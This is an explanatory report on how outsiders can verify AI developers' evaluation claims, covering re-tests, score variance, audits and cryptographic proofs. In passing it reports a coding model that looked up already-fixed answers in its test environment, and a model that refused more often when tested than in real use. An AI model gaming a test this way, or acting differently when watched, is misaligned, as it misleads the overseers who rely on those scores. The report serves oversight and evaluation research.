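A failed re-test can be the re-tester's fault. *RECLAIM* (2026) set several AI agents to reproduce results from the same 100 papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded with 27, Qwen3.6-27B with 13 and MiniMax-M2.7 with 10. DeepSeek's model therefore reproduced at least 17 papers that MiniMax's did not, so those failures were not due to the papers. The three agents also used only 10% to 26% of their available computing time, so some may have given up early.

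Agents can do much better with the right support. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a workflow that tracks an agent's progress and checks whether its evidence supports each claim. Agents using it matched all 158 targets in four papers, but when the researchers repeated the process, the agents divided the papers into claims differently.

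How claims are counted affects any figure such as "80% of claims reproduced". Suppose a paper has a table of ten numbers that all reproduce, and two other claims that don't. If the table counts as one claim, one of three claims reproduced, or 33%. If each number counts separately, ten of twelve did, or 83%. The same paper could fall below SAI's 40% line or above its 80% line.

Human teams using AI agents also disagree. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a 19-day event at which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 of the conference's papers. They fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some apparent refutations turned out to be wrong. Abid counts at least one "falsified" or contested claim in 23% of the papers, but "falsified" here means that a claim was shown to be false, not that anyone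 falsified data.

Reading a paper's code takes less work than running it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 papers from another leading conference with their code. It found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, mostly missing code and differences between what a paper described and what its code did. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% of them incorrect. Only 8% of papers had code that, according to the agent, produced every result it tried to trace.

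Less careful checks produce more false alarms. 程 describes a GPT-5 system that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of the AI papers it read. Its precision was 83.2%, so about one flag in six was wrong, and more than half of the errors were in mathematics and formulas. The 99.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many papers have false results, let alone dishonest ones.

All these papers had passed peer review, and most had at least some public code. Outsiders who want to repeat a test from a system card usually have less to work with. The card may omit even the number of questions.

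### The same model with different scores

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, has measured how much a score depends on details that readers seldom see. The table combines results from Epoch's *Why benchmarking is hard* with figures from Epoch's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

| What changed | Model and test | Effect on the score |
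|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt and randomness of the answers | gpt-oss, science questions | 74% to 80% |
| Harness | GPT-5, software repair | Up to 11 points |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking, software repair | Up to 15 points |
| Software interface used to reach the model | MiniMax's model, customer-service tasks | 23 points, by MiniMax's own measurement |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6, science questions | About 80% to under 40% |

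The science test, GPQA-Diamond, is simple to run because it has only 198 questions, each with four possible answers. Even so, four popular programs for running it all word the instructions differently, and they don't all use the same setting for how random the model's answers should be. Epoch AI found that these choices made no statistically significant difference to scores, which varied about as much when it kept the set-up the same.

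The harness matters more in tests where a model has to act, because it determines which tools the model can use. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, a re-tester using a different harness could get a score that differs from the developer's by 11 points even if both were honest.

The largest differences came from the companies that host open models. Some rejected requests when they were busy, cut answers short, or set a lower limit on length than they advertised. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers because it was testing the hosts. For its regular published scores, it normally repeats the test until the errors are gone. A less careful re-tester could blame the model for the host's errors, especially just after a launch, when hosts have had little time to fix them.

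Anthropic found a similar problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that use a computer's command line, did not match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's machines stopped any task as soon as it exceeded its allotted memory, while the leaderboard's machines allowed more leeway. Some attempts therefore failed on Anthropic's machines that would have succeeded on the leaderboard's.

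Leaving out part of a test also makes scores hard to compare. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified because of problems with its infrastructure. Suppose a model fixes 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed to fix any of the other 23, to 71.4%, if it fixed all of them. OpenAI disclosed the omission, so readers could take it into account.

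A re-test can also confirm a false result. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench, but The Decoder reports that the environment it was tested in mistakenly included later versions of the software, with the bugs already fixed, and that the model had looked up the answers there. Anyone who repeated the test in the same environment could have got the same inflated score.

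*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run each test twice, once with the developer's own set-up and once with a standard one, and publish both scores. The first run would show whether the developer's figure reproduces, and the second would allow comparison with other models. If only the first score matched the developer's figure, readers would know that the difference came from the set-up.

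### Two checks with a calculator

Readers can check whether chance could explain the gap between two published scores without running the test themselves. Suppose a developer reports 80% on GPQA-Diamond and an outsider gets 74%. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points for the first score and 3.1 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.8² + 3.1², or about 4.2 points. The 6-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

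With 1,000 questions, the same gap would be 3.2 standard errors and would be unlikely to arise by chance. It could still be caused by a different prompt or test harness.

Comparing the answers question by question reveals more than comparing the total scores. On a 198-question test, a score of 80% means 158 right answers and 74% means 147, a difference of 11. Suppose the developer's run got 36 questions right that the outsider's got wrong, and the outsider's got 25 right that the developer's got wrong. Chance could easily produce that split. If the split were 12 to 1, the difference would still be 11, but chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 300 tries. An outsider can make this comparison only if the developer publishes the individual answers.

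The second check is whether a score is possible. On a 198-question test, 145 correct answers give 73.2% and 146 give 73.7%, so no single run can score 73.5%. If a developer reported 73.5% for a single run, either the score or the description of the run would be wrong.

However, an average of several runs could produce that score. For example, two runs with 145 and 146 right answers give 291 out of 396, which rounds to 73.5%. The check therefore works only if the developer states how many runs it did.

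Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results with published scores for eight models. The last column of the table shows the closest scores that a single run could give.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score (standard error) | Closest single-run scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% (2.2) | 85.4%, 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% (3.2) | 74.7%, 75.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% (3.2) | 71.2%, 71.7% |
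| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% (2.8) | 69.7%, 70.2% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% (2.0) | 87.4%, 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% (2.6) | 86.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% (2.7) | 70.7%, 71.2% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% (2.7) | 48.5%, 49.0% |

Seven of the eight published scores could not have come from a single run of all 198 questions. They are probably averages, since evaluators usually run this test many times, so a score of 73.5% does not prove fraud.

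None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's, not even the one for Llama 4 Maverick, whose leaderboard rating had come from a different version of the model. Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. But the standard errors in its comparison were 2 to 3 points, so a developer could add about 4 points to its score without the difference becoming significant.

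Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. (A third party produced Mistral's score.) Seven coin tosses would give at least six heads about 6% of the time, so this is at most weak evidence of exaggeration. The comparison covers only one popular test of scientific knowledge. Anybody with access to the models can repeat that test, so a false score on it is more likely to be caught than one on a private test of dangerous skills.

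### Scores that are too low

Most of these re-tests check for exaggerated ability. In a test of dangerous skills, the greater worry is that weak elicitation makes the score too low.

Suppose a developer has promised extra security for any model that scores at least 50% on a hacking test. The model scores 45% with the developer's own harness, so the developer releases it without the extra security. An outsider with a better harness then gets 56%. That 11-point gap, no larger than the one Epoch found for GPT-5 on software repair, is enough to change whether the model needs the extra security.

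A higher score from an outsider is stronger evidence than a lower one. If the outsider's score is clearly higher and the model did not cheat, the developer underestimated what the model could do. If it is lower, the outsider may just have used worse tools. Two low scores that agree are also weak reassurance, because both testers may have made too little effort. Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually good enough for comparing models, but measuring the limits of their ability requires using the leading products built around them.

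A low score doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide a danger. To show that a developer weakened the set-up on purpose, an investigator would need evidence of what the developer knew, such as an unpublished run with a higher score.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Competitors have the expertise to test each other's models well. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings.

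OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but said o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall.

Each company had a commercial reason to make the other look bad, so the results that favoured a rival are the most convincing. Another advantage was that each developer had probably not tuned its models to pass the other's private tests.

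Neither company tried to reproduce a particular figure from the other's system cards, so the exercise could not show whether those figures were accurate. Each also knew its own models much better than the other's, which makes direct comparisons unreliable.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

An outsider can also review a test's method without running the test. METR did this in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI planned to release for anyone to download and modify. Safeguards on such a model offer little protection because users can train them away. OpenAI therefore trained the model further, as a malicious user might, to see whether it would reach the "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

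METR and other reviewers received details of the training data, transcripts from a trial on the older model o4-mini, and an early draft of the paper describing the method. They also questioned OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that related to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

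METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table shows its own count of what OpenAI did.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine. The difference may be the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

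Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA. Failing to draw out a model's full ability on that test could therefore have kept it below the "High" level. OpenAI added training data that more closely resembled the test. It also re-ran all the models on a corrected version, because the old one had overestimated their performance.

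METR also asked OpenAI to separate refusals from real failures. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 40%, but it was right on 57% of the questions it tried to answer. If someone trained away the refusals, the model might therefore score much higher. OpenAI published results for a version trained not to refuse.

OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for the "High" level. It first said it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it registered them.

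Without a dated copy of the thresholds, outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI set them before it saw the scores, which is a serious gap. METR suggests that developers could share their thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation, and update them regularly.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR did so and says its conclusions did not change. But those differences concerned the danger thresholds, the subject on which OpenAI had been least open.

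The review improved the tests, but it could not have detected an invented result. METR saw transcripts from the trial on o4-mini and relied on OpenAI's published paper for the final results on gpt-oss-120b.

### What to ask before calling a mismatch falsification

An outsider whose score differs from a developer's should rule out the innocent explanations first, starting with those that are cheapest to check.

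1. **Could the gap be chance?** The number of questions and runs gives the margin of error. If the individual answers are available, comparing them question by question is a stronger test.
2. **Did both sides test the same model?** They may have used different checkpoints, safeguards or hosting companies. Technical proofs of which model someone ran could eventually settle this, but for now outsiders mostly rely on the developer's word.
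3. **Did the re-test work properly?** Cut-off answers, crashed tasks and memory limits can all lower a score. The outsider should first use the same set-up to reproduce a score that several other testers agree on.
4. **Were the questions, prompts, harness, grader and number of tries the same?** If they were not, the outsider should repeat the test with the developer's settings. If the developer's score then reappears, it is genuine, though the developer may still have chosen those settings selectively.
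5. **Do the original records support the published score?** If the gap remains, the developer should produce its transcripts, logs and list of runs. Missing records are suspicious but may be the result of carelessness. Records that contradict the score are much stronger evidence.
6. **Who knew, and when?** Even a score that contradicts the records could be a copying error, so an investigator would still need evidence of intent or recklessness.

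An outsider can usually answer the first question, and often the third, without the developer's help. Answering the others requires increasing cooperation from the developer, and the last two may require an investigator who can demand documents.

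## Technical proofs: checking a result without trusting whoever reports it

An outsider whose score differs from the developer's has to find out whether both sides tested the same model. Cryptography, special hardware and statistics can help answer that question and several others about a test with less reliance on the developer's word. Some of these methods need almost no computation, while others still need dozens of times as much as running the model.

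### Commitments

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody can find a second file that has the same code. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret file, reveal the file later, and let anyone confirm that it has not changed.

Suppose the developer whose model refuses 940 of 1,000 harmful requests publishes three hashes on Monday: 7c41… for the model, e90b… for the test plan and 25fd… for the list of questions. On Wednesday it runs the test and reveals the plan and the questions. If it had deleted 50 questions it expected the model to fail in between, the shortened list would have a different hash from the one published on Monday.

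The developer keeps the model secret, but a month later it gives an outside evaluator what it describes as the same checkpoint. The file's hash is b3a8…, not 7c41…, so it is not Monday's file. The developer may have swapped in a safer checkpoint, or an engineer may have saved the same model in another format, which changes the hash. Either way, the developer must now find the file that gives 7c41… or admit that it can't. A matching hash would have shown that the evaluator had Monday's file, but not that the developer ran that file on Wednesday.

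Suppose the developer secretly runs the test ten times and reports the best result. If each request has an independent 6% chance of a harmful answer on each run, the best of ten runs will average about 95.2% harmless answers, instead of 94% for a single run. The model, plan and questions still match their hashes, so checking the hashes doesn't reveal the extra runs.

Hashing alone does not hide a short or predictable secret. If a developer hashes the sentence "our danger threshold is 50%", anyone can hash the same sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this. OpenAI could have used this method for the "pre-registered" danger thresholds that it would not show METR, and later proved that it had set them before seeing the scores.

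The order of events also matters. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't train the model on them first. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found in a pilot study that AI judges changed some scores once they learned which model had written an answer. It proposes that judges also commit to their scores before anyone reveals the models' names.

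Hashing is cheap. At one gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes.

### Signed, append-only logs

A log of every run addresses the problem of the ten secret trials. Each entry records the date, the hashes of the model and settings, the result, and the hash of the previous entry, and the developer digitally signs it. If the developer later deletes run 4, the hash stored in run 5 no longer matches the entry before it. The developer could recalculate every later entry, but the new hashes would not match those that outsiders had already saved. The log is append-only in practice only if outsiders regularly save its latest hash and compare their saved copies with one another.

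If the log is complete, a developer that publishes only run 7 has to explain the other nine runs. But outsiders can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete or whether every entry is real. Staff could run the trials on a machine that isn't connected to the log, or sign an entry for a test that never took place. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating people want to detect. To find missing runs, a checker has to compare the log with records of computer use, which requires access to the company.

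A computer processes each entry in a fraction of a second. *NanoZK* (2026), which uses a similar chain of hashes inside a proof system, measured about 192 microseconds per hash. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, says logs are the level of proof that companies can show an auditor today. It notes that Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts AI models, does not log requests by default.

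### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used this in *Attestable Audits* (2025) to let a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other run a test together:

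1. The auditor agrees the test code and questions with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing that key and a hash of the image.
3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall score.
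5. The chip signs the score together with the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the enclave publishes this attestation in a public log.

The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the model. The auditor has to load the questions for each run, so the developer can't secretly repeat the test. Users can later ask for an attestation that the model answering them has the same hash as the one tested.

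The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to save memory, in Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. At those speeds, 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes.

Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. They report that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but at these prices it costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. They expect an enclave with a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times.

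The compressed model also scored lower on a general knowledge test, with 51.4% against the uncompressed model's 58.9% on the GPU, though other differences in set-up caused part of the gap. An attestation can show that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, so a safety score for one may be wrong for the other.

Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could forge an attestation. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. According to noze, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 chip's protection. That exclusion matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing because the developer under suspicion may own the building where the chips are. Repeating the test on chips from several makers would make a result harder to forge, but a flaw in any one of those chips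 could then leak the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than on a trusted chip. It lets the developer prove a statement such as "a model with hash 7c41… gives these answers to these questions" without revealing the model.

The developer rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations and commits to every number in the calculation. Software combines the equations into polynomials and checks them at points the developer can't choose. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the check picks one of 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10³⁴ of passing. Random numbers mixed into the proof keep these checks from revealing anything about the model.

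*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied proofs of this kind to test results, but generating them was far too slow for language models. Proving a small image classifier's answer took 3.1 seconds, while a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes per token. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would have taken one machine almost nine years. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

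Newer systems handle models more than 100,000 times as large. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) produced a proof of a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, 1,000 requests of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic developed FlashProve with StarkWare and collaborators at two universities, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

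The table also includes times from Liang and colleagues and from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). The hardware differs, so the times show the general trend rather than a ranking.

| Source | Model size (parameters) | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 1 token | 46 minutes |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | About 124 million | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | About 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
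| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | Main operations only, 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| Solberg | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Help Net Security, on FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024-token request | About 9 seconds on average |

FlashProve's average comes from proving 24 requests together, so a whole batch takes nearly four minutes. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. Producing a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. Solberg's overhead is 41 to 50 times, measured against a different baseline. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an overhead of 249 to 341 times for zkLLM, an older system, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

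These proofs are practical for a short question-and-answer test but harder to use for long agent tests, because a single run can fill far more than the 16,384 tokens that Solberg's longest proof covered. A proof of the model's answers also doesn't cover the harness or the grader. South and colleagues explain that privately proving the score on a programming test would also require proving that the model's code ran correctly.

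### The copy and the original

The main limitation of these proofs is that they apply to a converted copy of the model. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the result can change slightly depending on the order in which the hardware adds them. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg and the FlashProve team converted their models to use whole numbers.

The copies behave similarly but not identically. Solberg's copy chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Copies of two similar models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. For FlashProve, Solberg reports that the copy and the original chose different tokens at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If differences occur independently at the lower rate, a 100-token answer has less than one chance in 1,000 of matching throughout. Ticong reports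 in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest provider running the model normally would therefore fail a check that required every token to match.

A developer could avoid this mismatch by testing and releasing the same whole-number copy. Otherwise the proof covers a model that is similar but not identical to the released one, and nobody seems to have measured whether the two refuse the same harmful requests.

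Each system also has gaps. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply. Solberg's proof covers the entire reply, including its random choices, which depend on a number supplied by the user. With exact arithmetic and that number fixed, every run of the test gives the same answers, so the developer can't choose a lucky run to report. But Solberg's proof is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a secret model. Anthropic had a computer check the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but does not promise that the software people run matches it exactly. FlashProve's code is a research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

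Spot checks take less computation than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate number in a calculation, then reveals only those on a path the checker requests. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. The check can miss a small change outside the revealed path.

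Song's FlashProve-Next runs random checks on the model in its normal form, so it doesn't need a whole-number copy. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% multiplies the number of checks and the computation needed for the proof by about 6.6. Song's full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

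### Testing which model is answering

Most customers can't see a model's hash and don't receive a proof with each answer. They can still use statistical tests to check whether a public interface serves the evaluated model.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test for whether an interface is serving the expected model. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers token by token. If two answers from the trusted copy usually share 20 of 50 tokens, but an answer from the interface usually shares only 12 with them, the interface is probably serving something different. To see how often chance would produce a gap that large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and measure the gap each time.

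With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as compression or hidden watermarks 77.4% of the time (the median across the changes tried), with a 5% false alarm rate. It detected nearly every replacement by a different model, but only about three-quarters of swaps between certain closely related Llama models. Gao and colleagues also tried the test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11. Each check cost less than $1. A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, because the provider may have made a mistake or compressed the model to save money.

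This method doesn't require the model's weights. An evaluator could save a few hundred of the model's answers during an official safety test and compare them with the public service's answers after release. Unlike checking a hash, this comparison would not require the developer's cooperation after the test.

Replacing only some answers is harder to detect. A provider could send 10% of requests to a cheaper model, or recognise the tester's prompts and use the right model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Honest providers also make testing harder, because they use different settings and hidden instructions. When *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted both earlier tests to allow for such differences, neither ever detected 10% substitution in 200 requests.

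The study's own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. It first corrects for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that still look unusual. With 200 requests, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

In one comparison, API-TAIL never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by the model's own developer. This closely resembles a developer quietly serving a slightly different checkpoint from the one it tested. API-TAIL also needs the weights of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have for most frontier models.

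Substitution can distort re-tests as well. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 unofficial resellers of well-known AI models in use across 187 research papers. Of the 24 model offerings they tested, 11 failed an identity check. On measures of harmful behaviour, some resold models looked safer than the official ones and others looked nearly twice as harmful. Anyone who re-tests a model through a reseller could wrongly accuse its developer of reporting a false score. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it.

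### Valid proofs of poor tests

Each method would expose some ways of turning 940 refusals into a reported 99%, but not others.

| How the developer gets 99% | What would expose it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty grader counts warnings as refusals | A person reading the answers | An attestation that the grader ran exactly as written |
| It reports only a second run with safety instructions on | A complete log that includes the settings | A proof of the second run |
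| It deletes 50 failed questions | A hash of the full list, published before the test | A commitment made after the deletion |
| It types in 990 without running the test | A demand for an attestation or zero-knowledge proof | A signed log, if staff also invent the entries |

A proof also covers only the parts of the system that its designers included. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a filter that, according to Anthropic's Fable system card, would silently weaken the model's answers if it detected certain AI development work. Users would receive worse answers, but the model's weights, and therefore their hash, would stay the same. A commitment meant to cover the released product has to include its filters and hidden instructions as well as its weights.

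Even a proof that covers everything can't make a test worth running. A developer could prove that its model refused 99% of 1,000 crude requests that no serious attacker would send. South and colleagues accept that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Evaluation awareness creates the same problem, as in the earlier example of a model that refused 94% of requests in a test but only 74% in real use. The hashes, log and proof could all be valid, and the 94% figure would still mislead anyone deciding whether to release the model.

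## Audits in practice: access, time, money and the right to publish

A hash or a zero-knowledge proof can show which model answered which questions, but not whether the developer withheld a worse run or picked an easy test. To find that out, someone has to go through the company's records and talk to its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, defines this work as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims". Auditors would also judge a company's systems and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information for both tasks.

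Several of the proposal's 48 authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if developers adopted it. But the proposal also says that the audits available today are unlikely to detect fraud, which does little to promote the evaluators' services.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The proposal calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

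| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, records of computer use, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs |
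| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to the models and to any record or process | Most concealment; serious misstatements | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

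Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it refuses 94%. An AAL-1 auditor could send the model other harmful requests and notice that it refused fewer than expected, but would accept the company's account of how it got its figure. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and reads some of the logs. If the refusal test is in the sample, the auditor should notice deleted questions or missing transcripts.

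At AAL-3 the auditor can demand any record, so the company can't steer attention away from a particular test, but it could still tamper with the systems that produce the records. Only AAL-4 aims to rule out deliberate deception by the developer. Neither level was feasible in January 2026. According to the proposal, AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Until then, it recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. A developer determined to commit fraud could still get it past an audit at either of those levels.

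Audit findings also go out of date. A developer can change the model or its filters at any time, so an accurate conclusion may become misleading within weeks. Under the proposal, each finding would therefore include its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold.

### METR's reviews of risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how dangerous its models are. METR reviewed two on sabotage by AI models, one in October 2025 and the other in March 2026. In May it reviewed part of a third report, on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development.

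METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the non-public evidence that Anthropic supplied: a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate wherever this evidence influenced its conclusions.

METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. The update covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR promised another update if the actual changes affected its opinion. Publishing both versions lets readers judge whether an evaluator softened its findings between them.

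A review like this can expose selective reporting within a document, because an evaluator who has read the cut passages knows whether they contradict the published conclusion. It is much weaker against fabrication, because all the documents come from the company and a made-up score would probably appear in the full report and the internal review too.

METR had more direct access to the models in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, during an assessment from 16 February to 16 March. METR could therefore compare what the companies told it with what the models did. METR also stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so readers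 have to rely on METR's word for this rather than the companies'.

### Tests before release

Outside evaluators get models to test more often than they get internal documents. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit focused on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

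OpenAI describes this work as open-ended testing, with outside teams using their own methods. Such testing provides new evidence but usually doesn't check the developer's figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes between these purposes, saying that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods, or supply expertise. Only an assessment designed to confirm a claim will show directly whether a number in the system card is true.

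The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has published unusually detailed accounts of the terms on which it tests models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tested a version with the outer biological filters switched off and another that also lacked the trained tendency to refuse. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives its main results for a checkpoint that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", so SecureBio relied on OpenAI's word for which model it was testing.

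SecureBio also tries to stop developers from preparing a model for its tests. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares scores on those with scores on the others, because a model trained on the shared questions would probably do noticeably worse on the private ones. It doesn't share the solutions to private tests that it runs for developers, and it reports only overall scores so that a company can't work out which tasks to practise.

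### Twenty working days

SecureBio follows AEF-1, a disclosure standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, conflicts of interest, control over methods, and redaction. It says evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially novel system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the same period as appropriate for most serious risks.

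Few known tests have lasted that long. The table is based mainly on figures from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The table includes only tests with a published duration, which may not be typical.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
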